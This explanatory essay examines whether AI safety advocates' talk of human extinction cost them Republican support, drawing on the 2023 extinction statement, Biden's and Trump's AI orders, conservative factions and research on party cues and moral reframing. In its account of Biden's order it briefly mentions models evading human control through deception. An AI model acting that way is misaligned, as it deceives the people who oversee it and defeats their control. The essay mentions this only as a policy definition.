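# Did Talk of Human Extinction Cost AI Safety Its Conservative Support?

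## The claim and the American politics behind it

AI safety policy means laws and public programmes that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems, for instance by testing models before release, making companies report what they build, or requiring licences. In the United States it became partisan early. President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Donald Trump, a Republican, revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three weeks later his vice president, JD Vance, rejected the safety agenda in a speech in Paris.

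Many people who work on AI policy partly blame the safety movement's own message for Republican opposition. They say advocates talked so much about human extinction that Republicans took AI safety for a left-wing, regulatory and elitist cause, and turned against policies they might otherwise have backed.

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. Someone arguing for tests on AI models can lead with children, jobs, China or extinction. Extinction framing presents AI policy mainly as a way to prevent AI from killing or permanently disempowering humanity.

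### The extinction statement

The best-known example is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It also lists the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but no leader from Meta signed.

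Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that respectable people can voice. The sentence itself mentions no law, agency or tax, but in the press release Hendrycks pointed to global action as a remedy, on the model of cooperation against nuclear war.

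Since then, some video creators have also taken up the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on how to warn their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

### Three charges

The claim is that more Republicans would now back AI safety policy if advocates had led with something other than human extinction. The supposed mechanism is partisan coding, in which people come to see a position as belonging to one party, whatever its content.

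Within a week of Vance's speech, the policy writer Anton Leicht gave perhaps the clearest account of the damage in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. He wrote that safety had acquired a reputation as "a Biden-era instance of tech regulation", that it was associated closely enough with Democrats to suffer retaliation, and that it came from a movement that had chosen to address elites and neglect the public. He mentioned extinction only in passing. By his account, advocates in 2023 appealed to conservatives on national security and to liberals on the power of big tech. A reader can therefore accept his account of the damage and still doubt that extinction talk caused it.

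Republicans who call AI safety left-wing generally mean that it involves censorship and rules about race and gender. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, wrote that a number of Republicans hear "AI safety" as a polite cover for progressive social goals, and cited Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting standards aligned with "Biden-era censorship". These complaints have little to do with machines escaping human control. Warnings about that are more likely to sound left-wing because they resemble warnings about climate change, which also predict worldwide catastrophe and call for international remedies. Trump drew that comparison himself in September 2026, in posts that Mother Jones reproduced in *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

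Republicans who press the regulatory charge object to officials deciding what a company may build, and fear that delay will give China the lead. Extinction framing is more plausibly to blame here, because hardly any restriction looks excessive if the harm is the death of everyone.

The elitism charge concerns who is pushing for AI safety. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Silicon Valley billionaires, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story in Fortune. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold it as a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation steering policy towards existential risk. That version combines the left-wing and elitism charges and ties both directly to extinction. However, the money did not put its recipients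 at odds with every conservative. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy to the Horizon Institute, which placed the fellows, but also noted that national security hawks and effective altruists tend to agree on limiting chip exports to China.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and its donors fund much AI safety work. It began less than twenty years ago with a group of Oxford students influenced by the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine. They compared charities and found that some were hundreds of times more effective than others. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, recalls that the first EA organisation asked supporters to pledge at least a tenth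 of their income. Some members later took up animal suffering. Others took up catastrophes that might end the human species, including superintelligent AI, and some of them argued that losing all future generations would outweigh any nearer concern. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, names two donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. EA donors also helped finance Anthropic at its start. A third donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, badly harmed the movement when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years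 received much more of the movement's money than AI.

### Biden's order and what survived it

Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave Republicans their first large target. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had narrow core safety requirements. It used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence, to require companies to tell the government about the training of "dual-use foundation models", their physical and digital security, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

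The order defined these models by the dangers they might pose, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last is the closest the definition comes to the extinction statement. Biden's opening list of harms instead covered fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and risks to national security. His eight guiding principles included equity and civil rights, citing an earlier order on racial equity, and a say for workers "through collective bargaining". Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the results included guidance on the government's own use of AI and a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes. A Republican could find plenty to dislike in the order without considering the clause about loss of control.

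Republicans' stated objections follow that pattern. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised in a single sentence to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). That sentence includes both the left-wing and regulatory charges but does not mention extinction. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation at the free-market R Street Institute, called the pledge to cancel the order an unsurprising backlash against making AI law "by executive decree" in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

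Dean Ball, a writer who later served in the Trump administration and then joined OpenAI, offered a rival explanation just after the 2024 election. In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, he blamed what he called "everything is everything" liberalism, the habit of adding every other Democratic priority to every measure. He argued that this habit had already turned many Republicans against AI safety, so much that some wanted to close the government's AI Safety Institute. Ball offered an insider's interpretation, without data. But if he is right, the damage came from Democratic documents that put extinction risk alongside the party's other priorities, and toning down the message about extinction would not have prevented it.

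Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack. In another order that week (Federal Register, 2025), he called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", told officials to review everything done under Biden's order, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. In *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House also complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control". The head of one AI policy nonprofit told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies.

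Federal testing continued after the AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). In an order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under its terms, the order cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* stressed. Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan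 Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

In the autumn Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under his intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), and signed an accord with AI companies. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Trump's government asks companies to cooperate rather than compelling them to report, as Biden did.

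### The camps on the right

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* sorts American conservatives into three camps on AI. The Skeptics come mostly from the populist right, the nationalist and religious conservatives who distrust large technology companies. They worry about displaced workers, about children and families, and about concentrated, unaccountable power, and they favour measures such as limits on minors' access to chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the best-known example, and governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah share some of these concerns.

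The techno-optimists are the smallest camp but by far the most powerful for their size. They are roughly the tech right, meaning technology investors and executives, and their political allies, who support Trump and oppose most AI regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen both belong to this camp. They see AI as a race with China in which any hesitation could be fatal, and they want preemption, a federal bar on state AI laws.

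The great majority of elected Republicans sit between the two groups. They are instinctively pro-business and have no strong convictions about AI. They usually side with the techno-optimists but will make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for power. The boundaries are loose, and some disputes, such as the one over chip exports to China, divide people within all three groups.

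Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* describes a simpler split between secular techno-libertarians and religious traditionalists. It also gives reason to doubt that apocalyptic language repels the right as such. Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House strategist, has told his podcast audience that AI "must be stopped, slowed down", and compares the heads of the leading AI firms to the four horsemen of the apocalypse.

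### Whose support?

"Conservative support" can mean the support of Republican voters, of Republican legislators, or of the Trump administration. Each group had something different to lose.

Voters were more worried about AI than committed to regulating it. The Center for AI Safety cited a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future, but that figure doesn't show how many Republicans shared the worry. Leicht conceded that safety regulation polls well but found that it had very little salience, meaning that it was nowhere among the issues people put first. Extinction talk could have made voters stop agreeing with safety regulation, but it could hardly have reduced their enthusiasm much, because they had little to begin with.

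Legislators were mostly undecided, so advocates mainly risked losing a chance to persuade them. Both chambers explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, and some Republicans already worked with Democrats against the technology companies. Lawfare mentions Hawley's work with Amy Klobuchar on antitrust and Marsha Blackburn's with Richard Blumenthal on children's online safety. The party did not unite against AI regulation afterwards, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws suggests.

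The Trump administration took office committed to repealing Biden's AI order, so it never supported that policy. Trump pledged the repeal about six months after the extinction statement but within weeks of the order, so the order seems the more likely cause. The administration may still have been open to supporting some other policy. Ball noted in his Hyperdimensional essay that Trump had voiced concerns about AI in interviews. By 2026 Trump's officials openly disagreed. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* describes how Sacks talked Trump out of a planned order on model reviews in May, which displeased Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was worried about AI-led cyberattacks on banks.

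For two of the three groups, then, the loss would be mostly support that never formed, which no single kind of evidence can measure. Research on persuasion and party loyalty can show whether a frame can drive supporters away from a policy, but not whether this one did. Republican leaders' statements show which grievances they voiced and when, though politicians do not always give their real reasons. Bills, votes and orders are stronger commitments, and the dangers cited in them show which frames Republicans will act on. Polls can track whether Republican voters moved away from AI safety at all. Experiments that randomly assign people different messages come closest to isolating a frame's effect, but participants read a message without hearing a party leader attack it. Conservative campaigners for limits on AI have to persuade other conservatives, so their choice of arguments is informative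 too. In September 2026 the White House attacked AI "doomers", a mostly hostile name for people who think AI may well cause human extinction, and that episode is a chance to observe a direct attack on the extinction message. The midterm elections that November can show whether candidates' positions on AI hurt them, as far as the effect of AI can be separated from that of other issues.

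## How a warning about extinction could cost a party's support

A Republican who doesn't find the warning about extinction absurd might still reject AI safety policy because a party leader did, because the proposed laws seem worse than the danger, or because the case for them appeals to values that Republicans hold less strongly than Democrats do. Psychologists have studied each of these reactions, mostly to welfare and climate policy. The wording of a warning matters more for some of these reactions than for others.

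### Following the party

An elite cue is a party leader's signal to supporters about which side of an issue is theirs. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, tested the power of such cues by giving college students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. In his first experiment, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives, nearly all of them strong partisans, read about one of two plans. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and two years of college tuition. The harsh plan paid $250 a month for a lifetime maximum of 18 months, with partial medical insurance and little else. No real programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Half the students read that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans backed the plan. For the other half,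 Cohen swapped the percentages.

The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Conservatives gave it 5.49 on average if they thought Republicans backed it and 2.69 if they thought Republicans opposed it. Liberals gave it 5.46 with Democratic backing and 3.15 without. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings.

Students did judge the plans by their content when they didn't know which party backed them. In another of Cohen's experiments, 31 conservatives compared two such plans side by side. Those who saw no party labels preferred the harsh plan, by 4.71 to 3.00. Those who read that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the harsh one preferred the generous plan, by 5.00 to 3.57. The students who saw labels reported reading just as closely as the others and remembered about as many details. In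 the first experiment, students said the plan's details and their own philosophy of government had shaped their opinion far more than their party's position.

If AI policy works the same way, the words safety advocates chose matter less than Biden signing an order on AI and Vance speaking against the safety agenda. A bill to prevent extinction and a bill to prevent cyberattacks would both lose Republican voters once Republican leaders opposed them. The extinction message could still have done its damage earlier, by turning the leaders themselves against the policy. The evidence for that would be in what leaders said and did, and voters' reactions to the message would show little. Cohen expected cues to work best where a policy's merits are ambiguous, and AI policy seems to fit well because it is new and technical.

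His samples were small, though, and he picked students with strong opinions. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, ran a similar test on a national panel of 1,056 Americans. Each read about a carbon-pricing plan attributed to either Democratic or Republican politicians. In a later reply to a critic (2018), they reported that 68 percent of Republicans supported the plan when it came from Republicans and 49 percent when it came from Democrats. Opposition was 21 percent in the first case and 39 percent in the second. That is a large effect for a label, but almost half of Republicans still supported a Democratic climate plan, which is surprising given Cohen's results with students.

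Knowledge of the policy seems to explain some of the variation. In two large experiments, Tappin and Mckay (2026), *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that party cues had less influence on people who had received information about a policy. Getting people to think harder did not reduce that influence. Party cues also seem to work outside experiments. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, followed two welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to what their own party had done.

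Politicians follow cues too. Robert Inglis, a Republican who represented South Carolina in Congress, spent the 1990s calling climate change "hooey". He later said all he knew was that "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it", a remark that Van Boven and colleagues quote at the start of their article. Inglis eventually changed his mind and proposed a carbon tax that would not raise overall revenue. He lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin to a Tea Party conservative. When the researchers showed him their survey results, he replied that large, diverse samples were irrelevant because the 18 percent who cared enough to vote in the primary were "the real voters". Republican legislators could therefore oppose an AI law that most Republican voters would accept.

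### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay introduced the idea in 2014. Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

In the main climate experiment in *How solution aversion and global warming prescriptions polarize the climate debate* (2014), Republicans and Democrats all read the same forecast, that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then evaluated a policy to deal with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other form of regulation, 22 percent of Republicans said that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast. When the policy relied on the free market, for instance through new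 green technology, 55 percent said so.

Campbell told VICE News that the effect has to do with personal ideology, not party membership, and that liberals show it too. This differs from Cohen's finding. A conservative who follows party cues would accept a licensing scheme for AI if Republican leaders proposed it. One who dislikes regulation itself would object no matter who proposed it, and might start to doubt the danger as well.

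The extinction statement compared the danger to nuclear war, which could lead readers to expect treaties, inspectors and limits on what companies may build. Readers alarmed by those measures have a motive to dismiss the danger as science fiction. If the expected remedy is what puts them off, advocates could keep the warning and propose something milder, such as voluntary tests. Changing the warning while still asking for licences would achieve much less.

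But doubt about the problem explains only part of the opposition to climate policy. In surveys by Van Boven and colleagues, 70 percent of Republicans in 2014 and 63 percent in 2016 believed in human-caused climate change, judging by their average agreement with four statements, but many of these believers were unenthusiastic about carbon pricing. People who believed more strongly did support it more, but Van Boven and colleagues pointed out that this could be because doubters reject the policy or because opponents of the policy come to doubt the problem. Even after the researchers accounted for belief, support depended on which party had proposed the plan. So a poll in which Republicans say they fear AI doesn't show whether they would accept a law to reduce the danger.

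A frightening message that offers no remedy may also cause trouble. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) revisited a much-cited 2011 finding about people who strongly believe that the world is just. Dire climate messages had made these people more sceptical if the problem sounded unsolvable, and less sceptical if it sounded solvable. Willer and colleagues noted that psychologists disagree about whether such effects exist, so the finding is weak evidence for a claim about AI. Still, it points to a dilemma for anyone who warns of extinction, since leaving the remedy out and spelling it out can both backfire.

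### Speaking to the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from the audience's values instead of the speaker's. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, started from earlier surveys in which American liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on loyalty, authority and purity. They suspected that environmentalists were talking mainly to liberals. Coders who did not know the hypothesis rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces from 0 to 6 on how much each appealed to these values. In the videos, harm and care scored 3.66, and no other value scored above 2.69. The newspaper pieces showed the same pattern.

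For the experiment, the researchers recruited 308 people through Craigslist advertisements. Some read an article about the harm people do to nature and the need to protect it, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren reef. Others read about contamination and the need to purify the environment, with pictures of smog, dirty drinking water and a forest full of garbage. A third group read a history of neckties. Conservatives who read the purity article expressed more concern for the environment than conservatives in the other two groups, and the gap between them and liberals disappeared. The gap in support for environmental laws also disappeared, although the difference between conservatives who read the purity article and those who read about neckties fell just short of statistical significance. The gap in belief in global warming shrank but remained.

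The result is narrow because most participants leaned left. Their average score was 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The "conservatives" in the analysis were one standard deviation to the right of that, at about 4.4, which is just past the midpoint of 4 and some way to the left of the typical Republican primary voter.

The article about harm didn't significantly change anyone's views, so it neither won conservatives over nor drove them away. Most research on moral reframing concerns missed opportunities of this kind. To show that talk of extinction drove conservatives away from AI safety, we would need evidence that Republicans who heard the message liked the policy less than they would have if they had heard nothing.

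Feinberg and Willer (2015) extended the work to other issues, including same-sex marriage, health care and military spending, and found that reframed arguments were typically more persuasive. They also found that people rarely think to use them. They asked 93 liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance of a $50 bonus for success. Only 9 percent appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals, while 74 percent appealed to liberal values and 34 percent contradicted conservative ones. Advocates who feared extinction could well have made the same mistake without noticing.

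Other researchers had reported mixed results. Feinberg and Willer mention one set of studies in which the effect appeared inconsistently, and only among conservatives, perhaps because the messages were a single sentence long. They also cite a recycling study in which the effect on conservatives lasted 14 weeks. The technique can even reduce support for a party's own leader. Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates*, found that conservatives supported Trump less after reading criticism of him that appealed to loyalty than after criticism that appealed to fairness.

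Extinction is not obviously a liberal theme. Warnings about it usually appeal to harm, but a speaker could as easily present the replacement of mankind by machines as a desecration. Feinberg and Willer note that many Christian groups came to support environmental protection because they saw pollution as an offence against God's creation. Some conservatives already warn about AI in roughly these terms.

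### Leicht's case against a new label

Most of Leicht's February 2025 essay is about why better framing would no longer be enough. By his account, politicians in 2023 knew they understood little about AI. Few experts could explain it to them, so those who could were able to add their own warnings and proposals. Advocates were, in Leicht's phrase, framing the issue "on a blank piece of paper". Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met safety advocates repeatedly and went on to found the first government AI safety institute and host the first AI safety summit.

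By 2025 politicians had learned more about AI, or thought they had, and they no longer saw the experts as neutral. Anyone could look up who had supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Leicht argued that because AI safety now had a Democratic reputation, even a clever new argument would fail to persuade Republicans who remembered that Democrats had wanted the same thing the year before.

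Leicht then looked for other sources of political strength and found hardly any. Voters approved of AI safety but did not care enough about it for their approval to help much, and neither party had adopted the cause. Republicans punished it as a Democratic project, yet no notable Democrat had campaigned on it and few protested when Vance disavowed it, so a Democratic victory would not bring it back either. Advocates might still have hoped for what people in Washington call Secret Congress, the quiet passage of measures that neither party bothers to fight over. According to Leicht, this only works for cheap policies. AI safety looked expensive, both in money and in lost growth. It was also politically difficult because it clashed with deregulation and seemed to risk losing a race with China, so either party could gain by making it a public fight.

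Many advocates thought the answer was to learn "to speak Republican" and call the cause AI security. Leicht replied that "people aren't that stupid". He imagined Saulus, the former head of AI safety, returning as Paulus, the head of AI security, to ask Congress to limit the release of open models and to warn of loss of control. People would soon notice the resemblance. Advocates had already added secure data centres and tougher export controls to their programme, but their earlier positions still counted against them. Leicht thought a new name could signal a new agenda, but only after advocates had changed the agenda itself, which meant giving up some of their demands from 2023. He did not say which ones.

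He also told the movement to turn down easy victories. Advocates could still get safety language into broad state bills, or form alliances with opponents of data centres and with industries where people feared for their jobs. But if a clumsy state law later bankrupted three start-ups, opponents would blame the safety movement.

If Leicht is right, dropping the extinction message in 2025 would have achieved little. His account allows for an earlier effect, because first impressions count for more when people haven't yet formed a view, and one of the first things the public heard from the movement was a sentence about extinction. But he offers no evidence on how Republican legislators reacted to that sentence.

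### Replies, and the case for reframing

One reader who commented on Leicht's post agreed that security and safety were different, but thought this was a reason to switch from safety to security. Safety is about the harm we might do to others, the reader wrote, while security is about the harm others might do to us. The reader saw safety as a moral argument and security as a strategic one, and thought governments that care mainly about power would cooperate only for strategic reasons. A second reader recalled the scientists who campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. They found that they had to uphold the nuclear deterrent to have any influence, and they lost authority once equally eminent scientists took the other side. That history supports Leicht's point that a movement has to make concessions to gain influence.

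The experiments on moral reframing are a stronger reply. Feinberg and Willer changed only the moral argument for a cause, and conservatives became more supportive of it. But their readers didn't know who had written the article, and no opponent told them. An advocate who testifies in Congress has a public record. Reframing might therefore work on voters, who rarely check that record, but fail on legislators, whose staff do.

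Experts may not have lost their influence on officials. Bergan, Amakoh and Carnahan, in *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases*, write that the quality of evidence mattered more than ideology, even to partisan officials. This raises the question of what would count as strong evidence about AI. A test in which a model helps with a cyberattack is easier to show a senator than a chain of reasoning about future superintelligence, and an advocate could prefer it for that reason without considering party.

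Another objection to reframing is that many of these people actually fear extinction. Asking them to talk about Chinese spies or teenagers' chatbots means asking them to campaign for something else, and audiences may notice. Leicht seems to have worried about this too. In one of his *Political Strategy* posts in May 2025, he warned that transparent political opportunism could hurt AI policy with both parties. He had already suggested, a week after the original essay, that the movement should diversify its institutions and ideas. Different groups could then make the arguments they believed in, and one group's bad reputation would do less harm to the rest.

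The renaming of the federal AI Safety Institute partly tests whether a new label helps. The institute's testing survived under the new name, which seems to suggest that it does. But the agenda also changed, from compulsory reporting to voluntary cooperation, much as Leicht had said it must.

### Rival explanations

Republicans could have turned away from AI safety policy for reasons that have little to do with extinction. The simplest is that a party favouring deregulation will dislike licences and reporting duties whatever danger they address, even harm to children from chatbots.

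A separate explanation is that Republicans opposed the remedies because they were Biden's. If so, they would reject even a cheap rule that came from his order, and might accept the same rule from Trump. Inglis described the same reaction in his remark about Gore.

Dislike of the messengers may have turned conservatives against AI safety, as the elitism charge implies, but it is hard to tell whether that dislike came first. *Policy basis of group sentiments* reports tests of whether people judge a social group by the policies it supports, and mentions earlier work in which views on welfare shaped attitudes towards African Americans, a group that many associate with welfare. Some conservatives may dislike effective altruists because they dislike regulation. If so, finding new messengers for the same regulation would help only for a while.

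Industry money could also have weakened conservative support for AI safety. On climate, Van Boven and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil acknowledged the problem in internal documents while paying for pieces in The New York Times that cast doubt on it. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement themselves. But companies and investors who stand to lose from regulation have a strong incentive to lobby against it. Their money reaches legislators and officials more directly than it reaches voters, so a wide gap between what Republican voters want and what Republican politicians do would suggest industry influence.

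Rivalry with China gives Republicans a reason to resist anything that slows American companies, but not to resist every safety measure. Someone who thinks mainly about China can support secure laboratories, tests for foreign sabotage and limits on chip exports without having any opinion on whether AI might kill everyone.

The table sets out what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

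| Main cause of the opposition | Republican voters | Republican legislators | Trump administration | The same extinction warning from a conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction framing | Support falls when a message leads with extinction, even if the policy and the speaker stay the same | They back measures that cite children, jobs or China and reject similar ones that cite extinction | It objects to extinction talk in particular and accepts similar policies on other grounds | Still loses support |
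| Biden's ownership and party cues | Opinion moves after leaders take a position, whatever the frame | They reject Democratic proposals and accept similar Republican ones | It repeals Biden's measures and keeps some of them under its own name | Does well until party leaders object |
| Cost of the remedies | They accept the danger if the remedy is light and doubt it if the remedy is heavy | They back cheap measures and reject licences, whatever the danger | It prefers voluntary agreements | Depends on the remedy the speaker asks for |
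| Identity and funding of the messengers | Support falls once people learn who is behind a proposal | They question witnesses' funding but listen to conservative groups | It attacks donors and organisations by name | Does well, unless the speaker has ties to the same donors |
| Industry money | They stay worried and favour rules | They oppose rules that their own voters favour | It sides with advisers and donors from the industry | Does well with voters and changes little in Washington |
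| Rivalry with China | Support falls if a policy seems to slow only the United States | They back export controls and resist limits on American companies | It favours whatever keeps the United States ahead | Fails if it means slowing down alone |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and extinction framing can contribute to some of those below the first row, for instance by giving a party leader an easy target. But only the explanation in the first row implies that support should fall when the danger named in a message is all that changes. Later experiments on AI messages can test that directly.

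The last column matters because if Republicans welcome a warning of extinction from one of their own, the subject itself was not what put them off. A conservative may even have an advantage in giving that warning. In Cohen's first experiment, students of both camps rated a plan more highly when its backers seemed to go against their usual ideology. When Republicans backed the plans, the generous one scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. A Republican who calls for limits on private companies would also be going against the party's usual ideology.

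Such a speaker will usually change the argument too, though, and talk about God or the nation where a computer scientist would talk about probabilities. Feinberg and Willer similarly could not rule out that conservatives liked the purity article because they thought its author was a fellow conservative. Separating the effect of the speaker from that of the argument requires an experiment in which people read identical words attributed to different speakers.

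## What Republican leaders said against AI safety, 2023 to August 2026

Politicians' stated reasons for opposing something are imperfect evidence of their motives. A senator may talk about China because it sounds better than talking about his donors, or attack the other side's strangest argument because it is the easiest to mock, and outsiders can rarely tell. Government Technology looked at the donors behind Ted Cruz's position on AI and reported that the investor Peter Thiel did not appear to have given to Cruz directly for years. An analyst at the watchdog OpenSecrets added that Thiel's aims were not strictly financial.

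Public statements have dates, so we can check whether a complaint came before or after the event that people blame for it. They also matter because Republican voters can take cues only from what Vance says about extinction in public, whatever he thinks in private.

### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes at the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. The summit was part of a series of international meetings that Britain had started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He said he thought conferences on new technology were often "too risk averse".

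He said that American AI would remain the world's standard and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should create jobs for American workers.

On regulation, he mainly criticized Europe. He complained about the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online content, and about the GDPR, its privacy law, which he said cost so much to obey that some small firms blocked European users. He objected partly on free-speech grounds. He accepted that governments should stop a predator from reaching a child online, but not that they should keep adults from reading what officials consider misinformation.

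The speech's best-known line came about halfway through, in a passage on electricity. Vance had just said that too many friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he went on. It would be won, he said, by building power plants and chip factories. In context, the line is at least as much a complaint about energy policy as a reply to people who fear AI, though it sounds like the latter when quoted alone. Vance didn't say whose worries about safety he had in mind.

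A minute and a half later, Vance asked who was demanding the most aggressive regulation, and answered that it was very often companies that already had an advantage in the market. He said that when such a company asked for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This passage comes closest to the extinction statement, because the heads of leading AI companies had signed that statement. Vance questioned the companies' motives but did not say whether their warnings were true.

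His suspicion was also becoming outdated. Altman, in Paris for the same summit, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more" (Associated Press, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, Los Angeles Times). When Altman testified before Cruz's committee in May, Tech Policy Press noted a marked change from two years earlier, when he had openly embraced calls for regulation.

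Vance's examples of ideological bias were image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He blamed governments, businesses and nonprofit organisations for promoting "ahistorical social agendas" through AI.

He then spent about two minutes on workers, saying that AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. An advocate who warned about jobs instead of extinction would have been no more persuasive to him.

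Vance never mentioned extinction, doom or loss of human control in the speech. Near the end, he described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword and said that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but can serve liberty in the right ones. He thought something similar about AI, and conceded that safety concerns did not all "go out the window". If warnings of extinction had turned him against the safety agenda, a summit in this series would have been a natural place to say so. He may have left them out for diplomatic reasons, or meant "hand-wringing" to cover them. Still, a Republican who heard the speech would have learned to distrust European regulators, dominant companies and biased chatbots, not people who warn of extinction.

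### What his allies heard

Vance had left out talk of doom, but the R Street Institute included it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. The think tank noted that Wired had described the 2023 summit as a "doom-obsessed mess", and said that interest groups at the earlier summits had wanted to slow or even pause AI. It also called Biden's policy "fundamentally fear-based". But the fears it quoted from Biden's documents were that algorithms could be "unsafe, ineffective, or biased" and could threaten the public's rights, which are worries about faulty products and civil rights. R Street grouped these worries with the end of humanity, which is one way that extinction talk could have hurt policies that had little to do with it.

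Business groups cared more about the rules. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called the move from safety to opportunity "a much-needed paradigm shift", but feared that state legislators in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia would copy European regulation. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, quoted the passage about conferences being too averse to risk.

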